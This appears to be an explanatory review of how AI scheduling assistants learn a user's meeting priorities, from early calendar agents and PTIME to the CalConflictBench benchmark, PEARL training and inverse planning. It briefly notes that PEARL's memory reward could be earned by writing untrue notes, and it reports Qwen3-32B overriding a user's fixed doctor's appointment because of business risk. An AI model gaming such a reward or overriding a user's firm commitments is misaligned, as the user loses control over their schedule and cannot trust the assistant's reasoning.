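Their own method, CODuel, scored 48. It learns several typical patterns of preference and how much people vary around them. It also reserves some probability for a student unlike any before, at least 50% after 20 students and 5% after 350. It uses what it learned from earlier students only while this predicts choices better than learning about each person separately. When the team removed that check in a simulation where people had nothing in common, losses were 13% higher than with no sharing. Because the check works on averages, it can pass even when sharing makes results worse for one unusual person.

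*LoRe* (2025) learns a few basic patterns of preference from many people, then uses a new person's first choices to find the blend of patterns that suits them. This leaves much less to learn about each new person, but the blend is limited to what the patterns contain. If every pattern puts the director above a daughter's school, so does every blend, whatever Maya chooses.

When there are no data on comparable people, a language model can supply a first estimate of a person's priorities. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, asked a model how a person would make trade-offs, such as how much they would pay to save an hour of travel. They turned the answers into starting weights, then revised them using the person's own choices. Across seven datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards, the starting weights were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than starting with no information.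 On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, they performed about as well as data from a survey of 6 to 40 people.

On most of those datasets, the language model did almost as well without any details about the person, so it was useful mainly for its general information about how people make such choices. For Maya, it would probably describe a typical research director. Its estimates were also far too confident. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for plausible ranges, they had to make them about 16 times wider before the system could learn from choices at a reasonable speed. Even when the team set a wider spread itself, the starting weights for Chinese car buyers did worse than no information on the measure that penalises confident mistakes.

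### Hypotheses from a language model

A language model can also suggest explanations beyond a predefined list of features. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a model propose hypotheses about someone's preferences and work out what the person would probably do under each. The system then raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the actual behaviour.

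The model might propose that Maya always puts the nearest deadline first. Suppose this rule fits all four clashes and predicts each with 80% confidence. Her four choices then have a probability of 0.8⁴, or 0.41, about four times what "director one unit above student" gives. But a rule unrelated to Maya's reasons still has a 1 in 16 chance of matching four two-way choices, so a model that tries 16 such rules after seeing the choices will find one match on average. The assistant should give a new rule a low starting probability, or check whether it predicts the next clash.

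Leaving the whole inference to a language model has worked less well. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to simulated travellers with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. After each recommendation, the model was told which flight the traveller had chosen. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one choice and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and people went from 39% to 47%, while several smaller models did little better than guessing. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. The office equivalent would be to assume that everyone puts the director first.

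Training helped a great deal, especially when the models learned from the Bayesian program's guesses instead of the correct answers. Three small models reached 68% to 76% after five choices when trained to imitate the program, but only 53% to 62% when trained on the travellers' actual choices. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because the program's guesses show a model how uncertain it should be when it has little evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later examined one of these models and found that even its mistakes were reasonable, because when it disagreed with the program, it usually leaned towards the program's second choice.

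All of these models are much weaker than the ones behind personal agents in late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current assistants can do. The travellers were also easier to learn about than Maya, because their preferences never changed and they always picked the flight that suited them best.

### Rankings that run in circles

Suppose that when meetings clash, Maya keeps the director's budget review over the student's meeting, and the student's meeting over the visiting researcher's. But she keeps the visitor's meeting over the director's, because the visitor flies home that evening. No set of three utilities fits these choices. The Bradley–Terry model fits them best when all three utilities are equal, which gives each meeting a 50% chance of being kept in any clash, even if Maya would make the same three choices every time.

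*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that such circles can be systematic when options differ in several respects and a different respect decides each comparison. In Maya's case, these are the budget, the thesis deadline and the flight. Adding them as features would remove the circle, because the director with a budget to discuss would then count as a different option from the director without one.

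A single circle may also arise by chance. If Maya values three people equally and each pair clashes once, the three results form a circle a quarter of the time. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits a set of preferences into a part that a single scale can explain and a part that is circular. On a single scale, the gaps from director to student, student to visitor and visitor back to director must add up to zero. Gaps of 1, 1 and −0.5 add up to 1.5, so a third of that total, 0.5, is the circular part of each gap.

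Models that allow circles are harder to fit. The Bradley–Terry model has a mathematical property, concavity, which ensures that a program that keeps improving the fit will approach the best utilities. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that no model with a fixed set of parameters can both represent circles and keep this property, so a program fitting one may settle on a worse solution. For an assistant with only a handful of clashes, adding an obvious missing feature is probably the better first step.

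### Preferences that drift

Maya's ranking may also change over the year. A simple way to allow for this is to give older choices less weight. With a half-life of six months, a choice made six months ago counts half as much as one made today, and a choice made a year ago counts a quarter as much:

weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

Suppose Maya kept the director's meeting twelve, nine and six months ago, and the student's this week. The weights for the director are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.50, which add up to 1.10, and the weight for the student is 1.00. With a gap of one unit, the odds in the director's favor are e^(1.10 − 1.00), or about 1.1 to 1, so the probability falls from 88% to 53%.

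Forgetting also limits how much the assistant can learn. If a clash comes up every three months, Maya's past choices together never count for more than 3.4 new ones. Starting from even odds, the assistant could not become more than 97% sure, even if Maya chose the director every time for twenty years. As old choices lose weight, the assumptions it borrowed from other people also regain influence.

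The rule can mistake a temporary situation for a lasting change. Maya may favour her student more each week until the thesis is submitted, and much less afterwards. A deadline feature would adjust at once, while forgetting would take months. A bad day can also distort the ranking, because the latest choice always has the most weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated calendars leave out tiredness, stress and not being in the mood for meetings.

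New information doesn't always replace the old. *PERMA* (2026), a test of memory in personal agents, includes events that add to a simulated user's earlier preferences as well as events that change them. If Maya tells the assistant that students come first in the month before a thesis deadline, her choices from other months are still good evidence of her priorities in those months.

### Obligations as constraints

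The assistant can treat an obligation as another weight, or as a constraint that rules out some options before it compares the rest. Suppose it gives the school meeting a utility of 4. A meeting that combined the director, the budget, an urgent deadline and an important funder might reach 4.2, and the assistant would then expect Maya to miss the school meeting 55% of the time. If the school meeting is a constraint, no combination of advantages can displace it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars, where a fixed requirement to avoid pedestrians is more natural than a penalty to trade against other goals.

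In the calendars that Li and colleagues built, some events are labelled "cannot be moved" or similar, while others reflect milder wishes, such as a preference for mornings. In one case, a doctor's appointment clashed with a meeting about a moderately serious technical incident. GPT-5 kept the appointment. Qwen3-32B chose the meeting because of the business risk, and reasoned that people can usually reschedule a medical visit. Li and colleagues count this as a mistake, since a coworker could have stood in for the user at the meeting but not at the doctor's.

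Maya has never moved a school meeting, but the assistant can't tell from this whether these meetings are fixed or merely very important. Suppose school meetings have clashed with something else five times. If they are fixed, the probability that she kept all five is 1. If they rank three units above the things they usually clash with, she keeps each one 95% of the time, and the probability drops to 0.78. Starting from even odds, the assistant ends up only 56% sure that the meetings are fixed. To reach odds of 20 to 1, it would need to see 62 clashes in which she kept the school meeting every time. The school contacts Maya twice a term, so with three terms a year this would take more than ten years even if every contact led to a clash.

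Fitting the Bradley–Terry model without a prior would hide this uncertainty. Butler and Whelan explain that when one option has won every comparison, the best-fitting probability that it wins again is exactly 1, which means an infinite gap in utility. Two clashes are enough to produce that result, so a committee meeting that Maya has kept twice out of habit would look as immovable as the school.

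Constraints are also hard to separate from strong preferences in general, because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that most methods avoid this problem by taking the person's values as given and inferring only the constraints. Maya's assistant doesn't know her values or her constraints. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a method that uses extra information, a ranking of groups of examples, to learn how serious different violations are. Maya could sort a few past weeks into good, tolerable and bad, and the assistant could look for what went wrong in the bad ones.

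A clash with a much more important event than usual would also help the assistant tell whether the school meeting is fixed. If the meeting is merely very important, Maya should value some other event equally, and she would keep the meeting only half the time when the two clash. Keeping it once in such a clash would double the odds that it is fixed, which is as much evidence as 14 ordinary clashes provide. A wrong guess would also hurt Maya most in these clashes, so the assistant should try to find out before one happens.

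## What calendar agents have learned from their users

For more than thirty years, researchers have been building calendar programs that learn from their users. One of the first was CAP, the Calendar Apprentice, which Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (1994). When someone added a meeting, CAP suggested details such as its length and location, which the user could accept or replace. Each night, CAP relearned its rules from the finished entries. From Maya's calendar it might have learned that a meeting with one doctoral student lasts an hour and takes place in her office.

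Mitchell and colleagues drew on about five years of CAP use, added up across users. Kozierok and Maes (1992) reported in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* that learned rules of this kind often did better than rules programmers had written by hand. CAP's rules did worst around the start of a semester, when timetables changed and older entries became a poor guide. Even so, rooms and durations are much easier to learn than priorities, because Maya fills them in for every meeting and they repeat from week to week. CAP could have become very good at predicting where she meets her student without learning when she would postpone the meeting.

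### Learning from remembered decisions

The agent that Kozierok and Maes built at MIT came closer to Maya's problem, because it predicted whether a user would accept an invitation, decline it or ask for another time. It stored every decision the user made, along with 32 details of the situation, including any conflicting meetings and how busy the user was that day and week. When a new invitation arrived, the agent found the five most similar stored situations and predicted an action from what the user had done in them.

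The agent also learned from the user's behaviour what counted as similar. If Maya had always treated invitations from her director and from an outside funder the same way, the agent would treat them as nearly interchangeable, although only the director appears on her organisation chart.

With each prediction, the agent gave a confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ ÷ n₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ n₂)) × (n ÷ 5)

Here *n₁* is the number of the five situations that led to the predicted action, and *d₁* is the distance to the closest of them. The values *n₂* and *d₂* are defined the same way for other actions, and *n* is *n₁* plus *n₂*. Situations that are too distant don't count, so confidence stays low when the agent has seen few similar situations.

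For Maya's Thursday, the agent might find five similar clashes. She kept the director's meeting in three, the closest at a distance of 4, and the student's in two, the closest at a distance of 6. The agent's confidence that she will keep the director's meeting is then 1 − (4 ÷ 3) ÷ (6 ÷ 2), or 56%. If the closest clash in which she kept the student's meeting were also at a distance of 4, confidence would fall to 33%.

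These figures are not probabilities, so an agent that reports 56% might be right nine times out of ten or half the time. Maya could find out which only by checking its record. Kozierok and Maes planned to show users graphs of past predictions, with the confidence of each and whether it was correct, so that users could judge how much to trust the agent.

Users could then set two thresholds. Above the lower one, the agent showed its prediction and, if asked, the earlier situations behind it. Above the higher one, it could act without checking first. Users could add further conditions, such as a minimum time before the meeting, and could ask for a report of what the agent had done on its own.

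Alongside its memory, the agent kept a priority weight for each person and each meeting topic. All started at a neutral value, and the user could change them by hand. When the agent made a wrong prediction, it explained its reasoning and asked whether it had given too much or too little importance to something, such as the person who called the meeting. If the user said yes, it adjusted that weight.

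The adjustment was larger when the user's action differed more from the prediction. Moving an existing meeting to make room for a new one counted as very positive, accepting an invitation as moderately positive, asking for another time as moderately negative, and declining as very negative. If the agent expected Maya to decline a meeting with her student and she cancelled something else to attend, it would raise the student's weight by more than if she had merely accepted. But it would raise the student's weight only if she gave the student's importance as a reason. If she said the thesis mattered, the agent would raise that topic's weight instead. One such answer could rule out some of the explanations that fit her four earlier clashes, provided she judges her own reasons correctly.

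The agents also used these weights to find times for group meetings. Each agent estimated how convenient a time would be for its own user and reported how important that user considered each of the other people. The agent arranging the meeting multiplied each person's convenience by the total importance that the others gave them, then added up the results. The numbers in this example are invented:

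| Person | Importance to the others | Convenience of 10:00 | Convenience of 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 150 | 90 | 40 |
| Maya | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Student | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| Weighted total | | 21,900 | 18,600 |

Without the weights, 15:00 would win by 190 to 170. With them, the director's preference decides the time. A person's importance could be negative, so the formula could even lower a time's score because someone unpopular liked it.

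Kozierok and Maes tested the system on simulated meetings of a group much like Maya's, with a professor, her director and six students. They based most of the simulated people on real ones, gave each a regular schedule and preferences about when to meet, and decided how each would respond to a series of requests. Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random. After that, wrong predictions became much rarer, and the agents' confidence rose for correct predictions but mostly not for wrong ones.

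The agents learned more slowly about people with complicated habits. One person with unusual preferences was still fairly easy to predict, because they avoided weekly meetings and so received many separate but similar requests, which gave the agent more decisions to learn from. Maya's weekly meeting with her student gives an assistant far fewer decisions to learn from, since she may have agreed to the whole series with one click.

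The test couldn't show how the agents would cope with real people, whose responses don't come from a list of characteristics. Kozierok and Maes planned field tests. They also wanted users to be able to tell the agent when some of their recent behaviour would soon stop being a useful guide. University timetables change often, even though people's more general preferences may not. Maya might want to mark a month of unusual decisions before a thesis deadline as temporary.

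### PTIME and the trouble with measuring success

The next big attempt was PTIME (Personalized Time Management), the calendar agent from the CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) project. CALO was a six-year project funded by the US military research agency DARPA, and it led to several spin-outs, including Siri (*Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, 2016). In *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (2006), Berry, Conley and colleagues wrote that such an agent has to schedule well, fit into people's normal way of working, and respect their authority and privacy.

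PTIME dealt mainly with requests that nobody can satisfy in full. If Maya wants an hour with four people on Tuesday afternoon and they have no free hour in common then, she could shorten the meeting, move it to another day or leave someone out. People differ in which of these they prefer.

In *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2007) studied what people consider when scheduling meetings. They interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI International, which was building PTIME, and asked them to record a week of meeting requests and negotiations. People mentioned a meeting's importance and urgency, their relationship to the host and the other participants, how often the meeting had already moved, and how much it would disrupt the rest of their schedule. The weight they gave each factor varied considerably. Some also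 had firm limits, such as no meetings on Friday afternoons because of childcare.

An earlier version of PTIME learned only which days and times people liked. The new one scored each possible schedule on seven criteria: the time, the length, overlaps with other meetings, the location, the participants, changes to existing meetings and other people's preferences. It combined the scores with this formula:

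F = Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ min(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Each *z* is a score between 0 and 1. The first sum is a weighted total, like the one in the table of Thursday's features. The second sum runs over pairs of criteria, and a positive *aᵢⱼ* raises the score of a schedule that does well on both. With seven criteria there are 7 single weights and 21 pair weights, so 28 numbers describe a person's preferences.

The pair weights can change which schedule scores highest. Suppose all four of Maya's people could meet for half an hour on Tuesday, which scores 1 for participants and 0.5 for length, or three of them could meet for 45 minutes, which scores 0.75 for both. A plain average gives each option 0.75. If Maya's single weights are both 0.3 and the pair weight is 0.4, the first option scores 0.65 and the second still scores 0.75, because a good meeting for her needs both enough people and enough time.

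In interviews, users had said that it mattered how stable a schedule is and how much it disturbs existing plans. Berry and colleagues left both out of their model of users' preferences because each depends on the entire schedule, which would have made the scheduling software's search for good options too slow.

New users could sort the criteria by importance on a screen, and PTIME turned their answers into weights. If someone's answers contradicted each other, PTIME relaxed or dropped some without asking, because Berry and colleagues thought asking about the contradictions would only confuse people. Anyone who skipped this step started with equal weights and no pair weights.

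PTIME then learned from use. It typically showed about ten possible schedules, mixing those it ranked highest with some that were deliberately different. When the user picked one, it treated the choice as a sign that this schedule was better than the others and adjusted a second set of weights. It blended the two sets:

weight used = α × stated weight + (1 − α) × learned weight

As α falls over time, PTIME gives less weight to what the user said at the start and more to what they choose. If Maya's answers imply a weight of 0.4 for participants but her choices imply 0.1, the blend is 0.34 when α is 0.8 and 0.16 when it is 0.2. This is sensible if people describe their priorities badly. But if Maya picks the first tolerable option because she is busy, PTIME's estimate will slowly move away from what she wants.

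People usually found an acceptable schedule among the first three options, and Berry and colleagues suspected that they took the first acceptable one. So the system may well have learned partly from the order in which it had listed the options, much as an assistant that sorts Maya's mail learns from its own sorting.

The learning algorithm recovered the preferences of simulated users, who chose consistently. The preferences that real users entered matched their "true" ones only weakly, and Berry and colleagues couldn't show that a model built from people's own answers worked better than one filled with random numbers, or that the algorithm converged on what real users wanted. The study had few participants and little data to learn from, so this doesn't prove that the learning failed.

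Users were satisfied with PTIME, and no less so when its model of their preferences was poor. This makes user satisfaction a questionable way to judge an assistant. An assistant that offers Maya several reasonable options can please her without knowing her priorities, because she makes the choice, but the same assistant might do badly if it had to choose for her.

In *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (2018), Yorke-Smith, one of PTIME's developers, concluded that the project had concentrated too much on the technology and too little on whether people found it useful and usable. The tests measured how much learning improved performance in a controlled setting meant to imitate a period of real use. Such a setting leaves out some of what affects people's behaviour, so researchers need to test the system in daily work, which costs much more. Tests of a complete system can also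 give the wrong impression of one of its parts, as PTIME's satisfied users illustrate. Yorke-Smith added that a test in real use depends on whether people find the system easy to adopt.

The team put a related assistant into everyday use at SRI. *Emma* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2008) describes this calendar assistant, which worked with commercial calendar software and learned scheduling preferences over time.

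### A year of simulated clashes

Li and colleagues avoided the shortage of data by inventing users and simulating their calendars. Their benchmark, CalConflictBench, published in January 2026, tests whether an agent can learn a person's priorities from a year of scheduling conflicts. The researchers wrote those priorities themselves, so they know the right answer to every conflict, an advantage PTIME's developers never had with real people.

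Each simulated user has a job, a set of regular meetings and several weighted principles that each apply to meetings with certain features, such as a deadline. To create a clash, the software picked a regular meeting and set whether the user would keep it. If the user would keep it, the software added other meetings that looked plausible but mattered less under the user's principles. Otherwise, it added one that the user had a strong reason to prefer, along with some weaker alternatives. Two human reviewers checked each clash separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

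In one example, a doctoral student has five overlapping commitments. His supervisor, who runs the laboratory, will attend two of them, a short planning meeting and a reading group. The correct choice is a third commitment, helping a colleague calibrate equipment, because bad calibration could ruin experiments and he can catch up on the planning meeting with a written update. An agent that followed only formal rank would wrongly choose one of the two events his supervisor will attend.

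The example is also rather artificial. The calibration lasts from 14:32 to 14:40 and the reading group starts at 14:38, so James could attend both by arriving two minutes late. The benchmark requires the agent to accept exactly one meeting and decline the rest. The agent can't ask James a question, send someone else or arrange for him to leave early, all of which a human assistant would consider.

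The main test used ten simulated users from two organisations, with 104 clashes each. For every clash, the agent saw the organisation chart, the calendar and how the user had resolved up to 20 earlier clashes. It therefore saw the right answer after each choice, even when it had chosen wrongly.

Each clash involved five meetings, so random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 and a "thinking" version of the open model Qwen3-30B were each wrong 35% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong 38% of the time. Li and colleagues also had the models rank all five meetings. The correct meeting's average position implies that when GPT-5 was wrong, it had ranked that meeting around third, so it often missed by more than one place.

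The models hardly improved over the year. Li and colleagues compared error rates in the first and last quarters of the clashes. GPT-5 made 9% fewer errors in the last quarter, which would be a fall from 37% to about 34%. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B improved most, with 16% fewer errors, while the smaller Qwen3-4B made 3% more. A set-up that prompted a model to review its memory of past clashes before answering made 16% more errors. In tests with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, showing the model more earlier clashes didn't reliably help either.

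Li and colleagues argue that a model given only a long record of past decisions has to rediscover the user's priorities each time. The instructions may also have contributed, because under them the models had to consider the organisation's hierarchy and goals and the effect on stakeholders, as well as the user's past choices. A model that considers all of these may well put the organisation first. When Qwen3-32B chose the incident meeting over the doctor's appointment, it gave business risk as its reason, which is close to the considerations listed in the instructions.

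GPT-5 was more than a year old when Muse and Dots appeared, so its score is a poor guide to how well the newest agents would do. The benchmark is more useful for comparing ways of learning, because Li and colleagues also trained a small model to do much better.

### Writing down what the user seems to want

PEARL, the training method that Li and colleagues developed, gives the model a memory called the Strategy Hub, where it can record what it has learned. The memory starts empty for each user and holds up to ten notes in plain language, each no longer than 350 characters. When a scheduling conflict arises, the model can read and rewrite its notes before deciding. After a few months with Maya, one note might read, "Keep student meetings when a thesis is due within two weeks, unless figures need signing off."

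Maya could read and correct this note much more easily than the 28 weights in PTIME's model. A note can also state a condition that the system's designers didn't think of.

When Li and colleagues gave the memory to Qwen3-4B without further training, errors fell only from 45% to 41%. They therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the more highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For each clash, the model could earn four rewards, one each for answering in the right format, choosing the correct meeting, ranking it near the top and using its memory.

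The last two changed in importance as the training sequence went on. In round *t* of *N*, their weights were:

ranking weight = 0.5 × (t ÷ N)

memory weight = 0.5 × (1 − t ÷ N)

Training sequences had 20 rounds, and the emphasis of the rewards shifted from taking notes to using them to rank meetings, because the model couldn't know much about the user early on. In the fifth round, the memory reward had a weight of 0.375 and the ranking reward 0.125, so a model that updated its notes and ranked the correct meeting second out of five earned 0.375 for the update and about 0.09 for the ranking. By the last round, the memory reward had a weight of zero, and the same ranking earned 0.375.

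The memory reward doesn't depend on whether the notes are true. A model could earn it by writing that Maya always puts her director first, even if she doesn't. Only the rewards for decisions and rankings favor correct notes.

The model made eight attempts at each training sequence. For every round, Li and colleagues added up the rewards an attempt earned from that round onwards and compared the total with those of the other attempts at the same round:

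advantage = (total − average of the totals) ÷ their standard deviation

Training then made the choices with a high advantage more likely. The comparison has to be between attempts at the same round because the reward weights keep changing and because later decisions are easier to get right, since the model knows the user better by then.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B over 104 clashes:

| Method | Average error | Errors in the last quarter compared with the first |
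|---|---|---|
| No training | 45% | 3% more |
| Memory without training | 41% | 5% fewer |
| Training on correct decisions | 27% | 33% fewer |
| PEARL | 12% | 76% fewer |

A small model trained with PEARL made about a third as many errors as GPT-5, though GPT-5 had no training on these calendars and no Strategy Hub. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct decisions, also helped a lot. But the fine-tuned model learned from one clash at a time and had no Strategy Hub, so it's unclear how much of the gap between its 27% error rate and PEARL's 12% came from the Hub's notes and how much from the rewards.

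### Learning the user or learning the simulator

PEARL's error rates suggest that it learned both about Maya's equivalent in the simulation and about how the simulator generates people. If its errors fell steadily over the year, an average of 12% and a drop of 76% imply an error rate of about 19% in the first quarter and 5% in the last. An untrained model stayed at around 45% throughout. So PEARL already had roughly two thirds of its final advantage in the first 26 clashes, when it had seen relatively few of each user's choices. Some of that early advantage must reflect fast learning about each user, but some probably came from training.

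This is likely because the simulator draws a user's principles from their job, so two laboratory heads have much the same reasons for keeping or declining meetings. A model that has seen many simulated laboratory heads can make good guesses about the next one before observing any of their choices. With real people, this would mean starting from the average laboratory head, with the same risk of misjudging someone unusual.

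The training calendars came from four simulated organisations with ten users each, and the same software generated the test calendars. Li and colleagues don't state whether they kept the ten test users out of training. Even if they did, the test users would still have the same kinds of principles and clashes as the training users. A fairer test would use people whose priorities someone else had written, or calendars from a different type of organisation.

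The simulated users also lack many of the reasons real people have for their choices. Li and colleagues say their calendars leave out personal relationships, moods and fatigue, and they describe the benchmark as a controlled simplification, not evidence that an agent is ready for use. Maya might keep a meeting with a colleague because she wants to make peace after a quarrel last week. Neither the organisation chart nor the subject line would show this, and a note that she favours this colleague would be wrong by next month.

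Real users also give much less feedback. In CalConflictBench, the agent finds out after every clash what the user would have done. An assistant that only makes suggestions can get similar feedback, because Maya still decides. Once it starts declining meetings by itself, the record no longer shows what she would have chosen, and it learns of a mistake only if she notices and complains. The agent that Kozierok and Maes designed would have the same problem above its higher threshold, where it acts without checking. Maya's assistant can therefore learn less as she hands over more decisions, unless it keeps asking her about some that it could have made alone.

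## Inferring the reasons behind a choice

The methods described so far mostly treat a kept meeting as evidence that the person Maya met is important. A good secretary would first ask what else Maya could have done with the hour and what problems that would have caused her. Inverse planning formalises this reasoning. It infers a person's goals, constraints and relationships by calculating which of them would make the observed action sensible.

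### Working backwards from an action

The standard account comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, who proposed it as a theory of how people understand one another. The calculation starts with a list of the actions open to the person. For each possible goal, it gives every action a utility, which is the reward the action would bring minus its cost. It then turns the utilities into probabilities, much as the Plackett–Luce model does for choices among several options:

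P(action | goal) = e^(β × utility) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × utility) over all the available actions)

A higher β means the person picks the best action more reliably. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the goals that made the observed action likely.

Suppose that in one past clash Maya could attend the budget review, see the student, or do both by moving the student to Friday evening. The meeting with whoever ranks higher is worth 2 to her and the other is worth 1. Giving up her Friday evening costs 1.5, and β is 1. The assistant starts with even odds on who ranks higher:

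| What Maya does | Probability if the director ranks higher | Probability if the student ranks higher | Resulting probability that the director ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends the review, drops the student | 51% | 19% | 73% |
| Sees the student, misses the review | 19% | 51% | 27% |
| Attends the review, sees the student on Friday | 31% | 31% | 50% |

If Maya makes time for both the director and the student, the assistant learns nothing about which of them has priority, even though the calendar shows that the director kept the slot and the student moved to another time.

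An option she ignored can also be informative. Suppose she drops the student's meeting for the review, and the assistant initially considers it equally likely that the meeting that week was worth 1 or 0 to her. If she had no other time to offer, the probability that it was worth 0 rises only to 55%. If she could have offered an hour on Friday at an inconvenience of only 0.2, the probability rises to 65%, because she could easily have kept both meetings.

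Baker and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning with animations of a small figure moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. They told 16 participants that the figure was an intelligent alien, paused the animation at various points and asked where it was heading. When the figure walked around a solid wall, participants thought it about equally likely to be heading for either of two goals on the far side. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they thought one of those goals much less likely, since a figure heading there would have gone through the gap.

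The best version of the model allowed the figure to change its goal occasionally, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average judgements. The correlation was 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. A crude rule based only on the latest step had a correlation of 0.96, so most of the paths didn't require sophisticated reasoning. The rule failed when the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path wasn't. If Maya's latest decision is also ambiguous, her assistant should look at what led up to it.

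Another version of the model allowed for subgoals that lead to a final goal. Maya might attend a budget review mainly to defend the student's stipend. A simple count would credit that meeting to the director, although Maya went for the student's sake.

### When the alternative was missing

The assistant estimated a 0.88 probability that Maya ranks the director above the student, based on three weeks when she kept the director's meeting and one when she kept the student's. Suppose it then searches her mail and finds that in two of those three weeks, the student had already asked to move their meeting. Maya couldn't have seen the student at the usual time in those two weeks, so she would have kept the director's meeting whichever of them she ranked higher. Her choice has a probability of about 1 under both explanations, so those two weeks don't change the odds.

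That leaves one real choice on each side. If the director ranks higher, the probability of both choices is 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.197. If the student ranks higher, it is 0.269 × 0.731, which is the same. The probability that the director ranks higher therefore falls from 0.88 to 0.5, where it started, and the chance that Maya would keep Thursday's review falls from 68% to 50%. The probability of the earlier "director first" rule drops from 54% to 26%.

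The student might have asked in the corridor, in which case the mail would have no record of it. If the assistant gives a 50% chance that the student asked in each of those two weeks, the probability that the director ranks higher is 65%. If it considers only one such week, Maya's keeping the director's meeting should also raise its estimate that the student asked that week from 50% to 67%.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews two research traditions that infer what people value from what they do. Economists tend to explain apparent randomness in someone's behaviour by circumstances the observer can't see, while computer scientists more often treat it as part of how the person chooses. Maya's assistant should at least look for hidden circumstances before it concludes that she is inconsistent. In this case, searching old mail for a few minutes reduced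 false confidence more than observing several new clashes might have.

### What an action reveals about a relationship

Relationships affect what an action costs. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) give the example of two people at a food truck who take bites from the same burrito. They may be close, but they may also be very hungry and have no knife. In standard inverse planning, costs come from physical effort. Chen and colleagues added a cost for discomfort, which depends on how formal or intimate the relationship is:

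utility = desire × goal achieved − effort − risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk measures how much the action exposes the two people to each other, for example through physical contact or sharing secrets. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly discomfort fades as intimacy grows. The reward, effort and discomfort terms also have weights, which the researchers fitted to people's judgements.

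In everyday life, nobody lists the other things two people might have done. Chen and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3, read each story and suggest alternatives, usually two to four. It then rated every action for effort, risk and how well it achieved the goal. A separate probabilistic model used these ratings for the inverse planning. An assistant could also use a language model to suggest what Maya might have done instead, such as sending a deputy to the review or asking for the minutes.

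The calculation could help the assistant interpret a personal message. Suppose Maya needs an extension from a colleague and explains that her daughter is ill, with all the details. She could have written a vague excuse or not asked at all. Giving the details causes discomfort of 2 if the two are on formal terms and none if they are close. The assistant starts with even odds on those two possibilities, and the values are again invented:

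| Value of the extension to Maya | Effort of a vague excuse | Probability that they are close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 3 | 74% |
| 4 | 3 | 58% |

The message is the same in every row. It is good evidence of closeness when Maya had little to gain and could easily have stayed vague. If she badly needed the extension and a vague excuse would have been hard to write, she might have told almost anyone.

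Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in people's judgements. Across six experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories about two people who shared something, shared it more cautiously, or didn't share it. Participants made their judgements before and after learning what the pair did. In the first two experiments, they knew the pair's relationship and judged how much the pair wanted the food. They inferred a stronger desire from sharing when the relationship was formal, and a weaker desire from not sharing when it was intimate. In the next two, they knew how much the pair wanted the food and judged the relationship. Biting from the same burrito was weaker evidence of intimacy when the pair were very hungry or a knife was hard to get. The last two experiments extended this to situations such as sharing a blanket, comparing salaries and letting someone use an unlocked phone.

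In four of the six experiments, participants also had to work out how difficult the cautious option was. After seeing the pair bite into the same burrito, they tended to conclude both that the two were close and that there was no knife nearby. Maya's assistant similarly has to guess both her ranking and whether the student had asked to move.

The model's predictions had correlations of 0.991, 0.987 and 0.988 with people's average changes of opinion in the three pairs of experiments. A version without discomfort couldn't infer relationships. A version with only discomfort predicted the direction of those inferences but couldn't explain why they weakened when people were hungry or had no knife. Weights fitted to the food stories also predicted judgements in the other stories, with a correlation of 0.977.

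These correlations describe averages, which are much easier to predict than individual answers. The stories and conditions explained only 24% to 50% of the variation in individual participants' answers, depending on the question. In the experiments about desire, the full model predicted individual answers only slightly better than the version without discomfort. After seeing where the model went wrong, the researchers also adjusted it to give more weight to the alternatives most relevant to each question. Without that adjustment, in two of the six experiments, the full model had no clear advantage over the version without discomfort.

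The experiments also measured agreement with people's judgements rather than accuracy, because the characters were fictional and had no real relationships to check those judgements against. If most people would misread Maya's message to her colleague, a model that perfectly predicted their judgements would misread it too. All the participants lived in the United States, and the language model was prompted to answer as a typical American adult. An assistant using the model might infer that two people are close because they discuss salaries, even though such conversations are routine at Maya's institute.

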